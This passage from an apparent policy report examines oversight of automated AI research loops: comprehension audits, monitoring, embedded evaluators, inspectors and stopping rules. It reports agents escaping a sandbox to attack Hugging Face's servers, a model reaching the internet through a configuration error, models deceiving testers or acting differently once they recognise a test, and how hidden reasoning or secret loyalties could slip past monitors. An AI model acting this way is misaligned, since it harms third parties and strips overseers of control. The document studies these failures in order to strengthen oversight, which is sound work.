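Another OpenAI rule partly fills this gap. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* reports that any research task in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. But if a single approval covers all "coding work", the loop can still grow under it, so each justification should also limit access, computing power and the number of agents.

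### Comprehension audits

People can approve a safety case without understanding the system it describes, and they might have an AI system write it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (October 2026) proposed testing directly whether people understand the system. They quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more, and point out that a person can approve work at Anthropic's "leads" level without understanding it.

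Bodkin and colleagues' own data come from public code written at 224 organisations, and they acknowledge that open projects differ from frontier companies. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Over the same period, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for code with traces of AI use and to 46% for other code. This is roughly what one would expect if reviewers wrote about as many comments as before across nearly three times as much code, though fewer comments could also mean cleaner code.

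Each audit concerns one contribution, meaning a piece of research with a purpose of its own, such as a new dataset or a change to the training recipe. It may include hundreds of agent runs. The process has six stages:

1. Auditors with expert qualifications join the company and learn how its systems work.
2. They follow its research and watch for signs that people are paying less attention.
3. They choose contributions to audit, some at random and others because of their importance or a warning sign.
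4. They study the code and records, then question the people responsible at short notice.
5. They grade the result, and the company must respond to any failure.
6. A review board looks for trends and corrects the standards.

The meeting is like a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. In the proofs example, auditors would ask the team what its new training environment does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it can fail. The team may use AI tools to find and display files but not to answer. At least one person must be able to answer each important question, though nobody has to know everything. Team members must disclose anything they learned only after the work was finished, because the audit tests what they understood when they approved it.

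The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the behaviour of the code and the process it followed, and a good but less detailed understanding of the findings and their analysis. It does not have to explain why the trained model behaves as it does beyond what the field already knows, because no team could.

A contribution can pass, pass on conditions or fail, and a single critical gap in knowledge makes it fail. Work on it then stops, and no system that depends on it can be released, even for internal use. A team that misses the meeting faces the same restrictions until the meeting takes place, and an appeal does not lift them. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. If the team behind the training environment failed, a model trained in that environment could not join the research until auditors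 verified the fix.

Auditing a random sample of contributions takes less work than auditing all of them. If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. Even after 17 passes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16% (at 95% confidence). The audits are therefore good at detecting a company-wide loss of understanding but likely to miss a single badly understood change.

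Bodkin and colleagues had not tried the method when they published it. They suggest a pilot of at least 22 audits over about three months, with two full-time outside auditors and no binding consequences. The pilot would take around 1,000 hours of auditors' time, or about 45 hours per audit, and 150 hours of staff time. They admit that if it found few gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was bad at finding gaps.

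Comprehension audits are meant to prevent cramming by giving short notice and to encourage honesty by being blameless. Auditors who rely on the company for income might still go easy on it. A harder problem is that people can understand how a system should work but miss what an agent has hidden in it. A team might explain its data pipeline perfectly without having found the one poisoned example in 10,000. The audits can help show that people know what they are building, but the company still needs separate evidence about how the model behaves.

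### Models that recognise tests

Behavioural tests are useful only if a model acts in them as it does in real tasks. If a model exceeds its permissions in 2% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and behaves well in those, its measured rate would be 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate.

OpenAI recommends tracking how often models recognise tests, setting levels that block a run, and stress-testing for worst cases. A blocking level is worth having, but it can reflect only the recognition that people detect, often because the model mentions it in its written reasoning. If the company then trained the model until it stopped mentioning tests, the model might still recognise them without showing it.

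Outside testers may find problems that a company's own tests miss. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce, one of the outside assessors, will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. But a capable model may also recognise when outsiders are testing it.

Records of real work are the best check, but a company can collect them only by letting the model work. The sensible approach is therefore to start with few permissions and widen them as evidence accumulates. Evidence that justifies starting a small loop can still be far too weak to justify enlarging it because, as with the 300 approved changes, a clean record proves less at a larger scale. Even after a thousand tasks without a violation, a fleet of 30,000 agents that each do one task a day could still commit about 90 violations a day.

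Tests can still give good reasons to stop. OpenAI found enough deception when testing GPT-6.1 Astra to keep it from release. A bad result is no less alarming when a model can recognise tests, but a good result deserves more suspicion because the model may have behaved well only because it knew it was being tested.

### Reasoning that is harder to follow

A safety case that relies on monitoring a model's chain of thought has to show that the reasoning is readable and that it reveals what drives the model. Neither property is guaranteed to last. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, mentions that Korbak had investigated why monitorability dropped in Astra-class models. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models improve, which is why its first proposed threshold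 focuses on monitoring.

One way to keep a model's written reasoning informative is to hide it from the systems that assign rewards, which OpenAI recommends, according to The Indian Express. If a grader penalises suspicious thoughts, the model may learn to stop writing them down while continuing to act on them. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes that pressure, but the reasoning could still become less informative for other reasons, such as training that rewards brevity.

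A company can also monitor the model's internal activity, which makes the case less dependent on written reasoning. OpenAI's August account describes detectors that check this activity for every token the model produces and pass possible problems to more powerful AI investigators. The company estimated that this takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. But detectors most reliably find what they were trained to find, so a high detection rate for known misbehaviour is weak evidence that they will catch new kinds.

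The company should measure monitorability again for each new model by planting misbehaviour and checking what share of it the monitors catch. If that rate falls below the level assumed in the case for running the loop, the loop should lose permissions until the rate recovers. The test may overstate how well the monitors work, because planted misbehaviour may be easier to spot than a capable model's real attempt to hide something.

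### AI systems that grade AI work

A large loop produces far more work than people can read, so AI systems judge much of it. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher known online as roon, who wrote that staff have "really no choice" but to have one copy of Astra read another's output. If the safety case also relies on AI graders, a flaw in the graders can make both the research and the evidence for its safety look better than they are.

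Using several graders helps much less if their errors aren't independent, as with threshold indicators. Two copies of one model probably miss most of the same errors, and models from different companies may miss some of the same ones because they learned from similar data.

People can estimate the real error rate by checking a random sample of the work the graders approved. The sample must be random because reviewers who check only flagged cases never see what the graders missed. This works for mathematical proofs and simple code, but less well for research that experts need weeks to judge, and it will fail if people can no longer recognise subtle mistakes.

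AI critics can help by pointing people to likely errors. Bodkin and colleagues accept that use but argue that AI review should not replace human understanding without proof that it is adequate. Companies have long experience of how human reviewers fail, but much less of how AI graders fail when judging models as capable as themselves. That is a reason to hold AI review to this demanding standard, even if human reviewers have never met it.

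### When a case expires

Safety cases usually describe a system that stays much the same after approval, but a research loop is meant to change the system. Suppose a company needs four weeks to write, challenge and review a case, and its loop produces a new model every week. By the time its leaders approve the case for the first model, the company is using the fifth.

The company can avoid redoing most of the work each time by writing the case in parts and renewing a part only when something it relies on has changed. The division below is an example.

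| Part of the case | What can carry over | What should force a renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The set of tests | A new model, or a set amount of further training |
| Containment | The design of the sandbox | Wider access, or a model better at finding security flaws |
| Monitoring | Alert rules and staffing | A new model, or a fall in the share of planted attacks caught |
| Reliability of research | The method for rerunning experiments | A new kind of research, or more failed reruns |

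This could reduce a weekly renewal to a few days of tests and a short review. To keep small problems from adding up, each renewal should compare the model with both its immediate predecessor and the last model that received a full review, as suggested for pre-authorised changes.

The case for a new model must also address failures found in earlier ones. After withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to train the same base model further to create later GPT-6 models. The case for such a successor should include evidence that the extra training removed Astra's deception, because the training might only have made it harder to find.

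Some evidence can't be hurried. Nobody can show in two days that agents behave well over a month-long project. While a company gathers this evidence about a new model, it could use the old one or give the new one only short tasks. Bodkin and colleagues note that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A fixed delay would sometimes be longer than necessary, but it would leave time for slow tests and remove the temptation to skip them when a rival is close behind.

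No single interval for renewing the case would suit every loop. A reasonable rule would require a fresh check before any new model joins the research and whenever the company widens an agent's access. It would also require renewing the whole case at least every few months, even if nothing obvious had changed. The exact number of months would be a guess, since nobody has published data on how quickly such cases go out of date. If a loop produces models faster than people can renew the case, the company should keep the new models out of the research until the renewal is finished.

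## Who should approve, inspect and refuse?

A company can write an honest safety case and still expand its loop too early, because the people who judge the case often want the loop to grow. Research leaders know the work best, but they also gain the most from a quick approval. Outsiders gain little from approving a weak case, but they usually see less of the evidence. Approving, inspecting and refusing are separate jobs that a company can give to different people.

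The table compares five possible holders of authority, with current arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Who holds authority | What they can see | What they can block | How fast they act | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leadership | Nearly everything, if they look | Any run or change | Hours | The chief executive and the board |
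| Internal safety committee | Test results and safety cases that staff bring to it | Nothing by itself at OpenAI, where it only recommends | Days | Company leadership |
| Board committee or controlling trust | Summaries, and sometimes outsiders' full reports | Releases at OpenAI; Anthropic's trust acts only through the directors it elects | Days to months | The full board, or a large majority of shareholders |
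| Outside auditor | Whatever the contract allows | Nothing, though it can publish criticism | Weeks to months | The company, which can refuse access or redact |
| Public supervisor | Whatever the law lets it demand | Up to the whole operation, if the law allows | Hours in an emergency, otherwise months | Courts, legislators and sometimes a president |

### OpenAI's two committees

Under the version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from different parts of the company recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees that decision.

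The advisory group can therefore warn the leadership but cannot stop it. Under the first framework, from 2023, the chief executive also appointed the group's members to one-year terms, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*. An advisory group can still be useful because leaders who reject its advice create a record of doing so, but somebody with power over those leaders has to read it.

At OpenAI, this is the Safety and Security Committee's job. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent board body chaired by Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in the same reorganisation (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*). The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company,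 and oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI.

The committee gained a more critical member in September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as the founder of the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit, and a former senior adviser at CAISI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) reports that he thinks the industry, including OpenAI, is not on a path that reduces the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and that the committee has final authority over the release of new models. A research loop starts using a model before release, so the committee would need the same authority over whether the loop can use a new model.

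The committee also depends on tests that other people run. *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team* (Goryachev, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and moved the work into other groups. Under the 2023 framework, the advisory group reviewed that team's evaluations. Other groups may still run the tests, but the committee should know whether the testers now report to the managers who want the model approved.

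### Anthropic's trust and its internal critics

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023, have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. This gives them influence over everything the company does, but choosing directors is a slow way to affect a decision that is due this week. A sufficiently large majority of shareholders, whose interests the trust is supposed to balance, can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

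Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision in individual cases and had to share their conclusions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The 2025 arrangement was fast and left decisions to people who understood the models, but the chief executive was also responsible for the company's commercial success.

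Anthropic has an Alignment Stress-Testing Team that criticises the company's safety arguments. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models, the company gave METR an unredacted draft of the team's internal review. This practice takes little effort and is useful because managers can ignore an internal critic more easily when nobody outside knows what the critic wrote.

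### Embedded evaluators

Most outside testers examine a finished model for a few days or weeks. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with continuing access to its models, records and staff, and can investigate how a problem arose. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to such evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's so that they could observe training and question staff, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

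Amodei also said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that Anthropic's position had apparently softened by October 8. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

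On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require "narrowly defined" redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover.

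Model architecture is off limits to METR, although a research loop might well find its most important improvements there. Redactions can also remove more than the terms suggest. In METR's November assessment, they removed most of the key evidence.

Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level and is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Increasing access as trust grows makes sense, provided a critical report does not prevent an evaluator from moving up.

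OpenAI followed on November 16 with four pilots, whose terms differ widely. The table draws on thezvi, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether monitors would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
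| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing models' internal activity | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These pilots give far less access than employees have, and Transluce denies that its access is comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack. When contacted by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A larger omission, thezvi notes, is that none of the four will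 check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce can, however, take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, and will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. This is probably the best feature of the arrangement, because the committee can learn about the internal models that matter most to a research loop, while the public will learn only about released ones. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused.

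Even short visits have revealed problems. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack was harder because three researchers had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

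Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, the dismissals would give other employees reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator anything awkward.

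### What the White House accord adds

On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) notes that the accord signalled no government regulation for now.

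The accord extends the idea of outside assessment beyond the two companies that had pledged to embed evaluators. It does not specify how much an auditor may see, who chooses the auditor or what happens if the auditor objects. A company could therefore satisfy it with a much weaker arrangement than employee-level access. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four pilots but, as thezvi observes, did not mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

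A common scale would make such commitments easier to compare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. At the first, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. Higher levels give auditors deeper access and require them to take less on trust. At the fourth, auditors continuously verify a company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier companies and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

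The six-week Transluce pilot would probably sit near the bottom of this scale, and no current arrangement comes close to the top. A research loop needs the continuous part of the fourth level sooner than most AI systems do, because it can change fast enough to make a slow audit out of date, just as it can with a safety case.

### Inspectors at nuclear plants and banks

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could require embedded third parties to audit or supervise AI research, and point to two American agencies that already do something similar. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones.

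The NRC requires a plant's operator to give resident inspectors immediate access, on the same terms as regular employees. Staff may not warn one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. At OpenAI, however, the assessors must notify the company before they can properly talk to an employee it has not approved. Resident inspectors usually move to another site within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. They cannot shut down a reactor themselves, but the NRC can order the operator to do so.

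Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) have legal authority to examine all of a bank's affairs. The agency can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its officers. Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees but do not choose their examiners. Examination reports are confidential, so the OCC can see trade secrets without first negotiating redactions, but the public learns little unless the agency takes formal action.

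| | Embedded evaluators at AI companies | NRC resident inspectors | OCC examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | A contract with the company | Law and the plant's licence | Law |
| Who chooses them | The company | The NRC | The OCC |
| If they find a serious problem | They can tell the company and usually publish | The NRC can order a shutdown | The OCC can order changes or fines |
| What the public sees | A report with redactions | Most inspection reports | Mainly enforcement actions |

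Inspectors with legal access can still miss problems. In 2012, JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, even though OCC examiners worked inside the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data about the trades out of its regular reports to the OCC. Examiners of a research loop should be able to draw their own samples from the company's logs, because agents or managers could leave important information out of a summary.

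The nuclear comparison is also weaker because an inspector can spend years learning a reactor whose basic design hardly changes, whereas a loop's main model may be replaced several times a year. Nuclear operators also need a licence before they start, so the government can refuse by withholding it, but an AI company needs no such licence to use a new model in its research.

In the United States, CAISI would be the obvious source of public inspectors. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to empower CAISI to advise senior officials and frontier companies directly. Placing CAISI staff inside the companies would go further, letting them warn the government within hours and compare companies that are unwilling to show each other their work. But CAISI is part of a standards agency and does not regulate companies. Unless Congress gave it or another agency the power to refuse approval, its staff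 could observe and advise but not stop a company from going ahead.

### When the company no longer needs its staff

Employees have often been a check on the people who run AI companies. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter urging the US government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress. Employees can also refuse a task, resign or tell outsiders what they know.

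Employees can be a strong check on a company's leadership, as OpenAI's history shows. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. The board had the formal power to remove him but could not run the company without its employees. Staff may back the wrong side in such a dispute, as Altman's critics would say they did. Still, no chief executive at that time could have run the company for long against the wishes of most of its researchers.

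Automation weakens this check. Clymer and colleagues set the first deadline for their safeguards at the point when a company's agents matter more to it than half its technical staff. After that point, a walkout by half the technical staff would still hurt the company, but it could keep working. Fewer people would also see sensitive work, so fewer could report it.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply this reasoning to governments as well as companies. People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and enough refusals can stop them. If AI systems could do those jobs, a small group might no longer need anyone's consent. The paper identifies three dangers:

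- AI workforces that are loyal to a single leader;
- secret loyalties that somebody has built into AI systems and that others cannot easily detect;
- exclusive access to AI capabilities that would help with a coup.

A research loop could make secret loyalties especially hard to remove. If an executive trained a research model to secretly serve him, that model could write training data that gave its successor the same loyalty. After several generations, nobody might be able to trace the loyalty back to him. An inspector who examined only the newest model would need a test that reliably detects hidden aims, and no such test exists.

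Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against using AI to seize power, technical measures to enforce them, and wider distribution of capabilities and oversight. An AI company could apply these proposals by requiring people from two separate teams to approve any change to a model's goals. It could also log what senior executives ask internal models to do and let outside evaluators read the logs. Employees would need a protected way to report misuse to someone outside their chain of command.

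The argument depends on AI systems that could replace large numbers of officials and soldiers, and nobody has yet attempted such a coup. The remedies are still worth adopting because two-person approval and executive logs also protect against ordinary thieves and careless managers. They slow work somewhat and reduce privacy, but these drawbacks are small compared with the power that control of an advanced loop might give one person.

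### Dividing authority over the loop

People who ask for a larger loop should not be able to overrule those who refuse it. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not meet this standard, because the leadership that wanted to deploy a model could reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation.

In the proofs example, the research team could run pre-authorised experiments without asking anyone. It would need the internal safety committee's agreement for a larger computing budget or a new permission for its agents. If the committee refused, the team could appeal to the board's committee, but the chief executive could not simply reverse the decision. The board's committee would decide whether a successor model could join the research, after reading an unredacted report from the embedded evaluators.

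The evaluators would inspect loops but not approve them, because an evaluator who had approved a loop would later have a reason to defend it. They could take unresolved concerns to a public supervisor, who could forbid an expansion while examining them. If a committee missed its deadline, that would count as a refusal. A slow committee would then delay growth, which costs money, but treating silence as consent would reward the company for overwhelming its reviewers.

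Requiring several approvals has drawbacks. A committee may refuse too often, because it takes the blame for accidents and gets no credit for discoveries. Each body may also assume that another has checked the evidence. The company can reduce the risk of this by giving each body a different question to answer. For example, the safety committee could judge whether the safeguards work, while the board's committee judges whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

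### Capture, secrets, skills and favouritism

Inspectors can come to serve the people they inspect. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Accenture, a consulting company, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide reports that evaluators have published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Transluce accepts computing power, equipment and workspace from OpenAI but no other compensation, though OpenAI approves which of its staff may take part.

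Public inspectors can also be swayed by what an inspection would cost the company. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared an order to shut down the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for inspection, then let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. The agency's inspector general concluded that concern about the operator's costs had strongly influenced the delay. Compulsory fees and regular rotation would help keep AI inspectors independent, but the supervisor should also have to publish its reasons when it lets a company postpone an inspection.

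Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. AI companies fear that evaluators will carry methods to rivals, and the fear is reasonable, since a single training technique can be worth a great deal. Measures under discussion in October included barring evaluators from working at two companies at once and having company employees watch them work. Such monitoring would make it difficult for anyone to speak to an evaluator in confidence.

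The second measure would prevent useful comparisons. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and an evaluator who had seen only one company could not have written it. A better compromise would keep the on-site teams separate but let them send their findings to a small central group, whose members the companies could not hire for a year or two. An unredacted copy of the findings should always go to somebody who can act on them, as Transluce's will.

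There may also be too few skilled people. If each of the accord's six signatories had a team of six, they would need only 36 inspectors. But anyone qualified could earn far more building AI systems, and cooling-off periods would make some inspectors unavailable after each posting. Moving them into inspection would also take them away from safety research. AI tools could help search logs, but Greenblatt's experience suggests that people still have to check the results. Early inspections should therefore concentrate on a few decisions, such as letting a new model join the research.

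Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Even inspectors who know where to look can be more confident about what a company did and whether it kept its promises than about how its next model will behave.

A government could also use a public supervisor to slow every company except a favoured one. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so its leaders answer to the president, who may have friends and enemies among AI companies. Private auditors reduce this danger but cannot order anyone to stop.

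The law could give a supervisor the power to refuse but limit its discretion by applying the same thresholds to every company, requiring written reasons for each refusal or exemption, and letting a court review these decisions within days. Courts are used to reviewing refusals because refused companies complain. A secret exemption is harder to challenge because the exempted company has no reason to object and its rivals may never hear of it, so exemptions should lapse unless the supervisor discloses them to the legislature.

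## When should a running loop be slowed or stopped, and what lets it restart?

The power to refuse an expansion is little help when a loop that somebody has already approved starts to go wrong. People then have hours or minutes to act on incomplete evidence, and stopping may waste weeks of work. A company can make the decision easier by settling five things beforehand:

1. the trigger, which is the event or measurement that calls for a stop;
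2. who may order the stop;
3. what halts, from a single job up to a whole data centre;
4. how much time each step may take;
5. what has to change before the work resumes, and who decides whether it has.

In the proofs example, the trigger could be an agent reaching a machine outside its sandbox. The monitoring system or any employee could stop that agent's job at once. If staff could not explain the event within half an hour, every job using the same model would halt. The safety committee would decide when to restart, but could not do so until somebody had repaired the sandbox and tried hard to break out of it.

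### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED notes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers. The agents got out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran their own code on 41 production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained login credentials there and later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

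The intrusion was under way on July 11. Hugging Face detected it and shut it down without help from OpenAI. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents was responsible, but it did not yet know whose agents they were. OpenAI announced on July 21 that they were its own. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some signals from weeks before the breach "could have triggered an earlier response".

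METR, which investigated the incident independently, reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A trigger based on signs of hostile intent might therefore have missed the attack, but one based on leaving the sandbox would have caught it early.

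The trigger also has to apply during tests. OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during this test. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the attack. The agents did the most damage in a setting where OpenAI had deliberately removed protection to measure what they could do.

A single check at the start of a test is not enough either. According to Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, OpenAI relied on a fixed assessment of the model's intent (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). A long task can create new risks as it goes on. Alabi thinks each new ability or tool an agent acquires should prompt a new decision about whether to continue the task.

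### From alarm to halt

On August 18, OpenAI published a stopping rule with time limits. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

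The best part of OpenAI's rule is that it calls for a pause when staff can't tell what happened. Otherwise, a team might keep investigating while the agents kept working. But OpenAI only "expected" staff to pause the activity, and the rule had no condition for restarting it.

OpenAI later tested its expanded monitors by replaying the recorded activity from July. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents as one way to evaluate the system. In the replay, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face.

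This shows that an early warning was possible, but it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next attack. OpenAI expanded the monitors after studying this attack, and recorded agents can't react to being watched. The technology site Diario TI points out that the replay was OpenAI's reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

To try to catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI sends a second reviewer a random 5% of the traffic for which its detectors find nothing worrying in the model's internal activity. If an attack involved 50 separate pieces of unflagged traffic, the reviewer would have about a 92% chance of seeing at least one. For a single harmful act, the chance would be 5%.

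In September, a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. Business Today reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the run was still going. This is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI did not know about this escape when it built the monitors. But it is only one incident, and nobody can count the escapes that the monitors missed.

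An alert is useful only if somebody can stop the agents. OpenAI introduced Control Room in November to do this, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the servers running the model check whether that number still has permission. A monitoring system or a researcher can stop the job by withdrawing the permission.

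OpenAI's *Control Room* confirms that the delay is 35 seconds, counted only from the decision to intervene. The delay exists because the servers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking every request. In September, a person took up to 18 minutes to start looking. If the team had then used the full 30 minutes to decide, the agents would have stopped about 49 minutes after the escape. This would have been fast enough in July, when the agents needed more than 30 hours to reach Hugging Face, but a more capable model might need less than an hour.

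The monitoring system could trigger more of the stops automatically. False alarms would then interrupt some legitimate work, but pausing one job for an hour does little harm. It makes sense to let the system stop single jobs and leave wider halts to people, who would apply the same presumption in favour of stopping when unsure.

Control Room cuts off a model's output, but CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying research process may keep running. For instance, a program that an agent had already launched could go on copying files. Pretraining doesn't normally need output from a finished model, so stopping a pretraining run would probably require a separate switch.

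If Control Room fails, every request for output is refused. This is safer, but each outage would halt research across the company and give staff a reason to look for ways around the system. CIOL adds that OpenAI has released no independent test results, and no figures on how often it has used the switch or how many false alarms have stopped work.

Monitoring takes a lot of computing power, but less than some reports suggested. Constantin described it as taking "a fifth of the machine", but OpenAI's 20% figure is a share of only the computing power used to run the monitored models, and it varies a lot between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that the company did not say how much of its total computing power those models use. If they used 30%, monitoring would add about 6% to the total.

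### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped or held back several kinds of work between July and October. The table combines its own accounts with press reports.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack | Varied, with many Astra jobs still stopped in mid-August | A separate check of each job, with stricter isolation |
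| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | The attack, and evidence that Astra might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity | Two weeks | More secure environments and wider monitoring |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Until August 28 | New safety and security requirements |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | The September escape | 11 days, until October 1 | Attempted break-outs, repairs and no internet access |
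| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in internal tests | No end date | Further training, leading to a different model |

The first pause stopped the most kinds of work at once, and OpenAI soon restored code execution in a more limited form. In August it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. So the pause had also interrupted research that might have made the models safer.

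The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its release, and a model withheld from customers can still be used in the research loop. A stopping rule for the loop would also have to bar the model from internal research, at least until further training had dealt with its deception.

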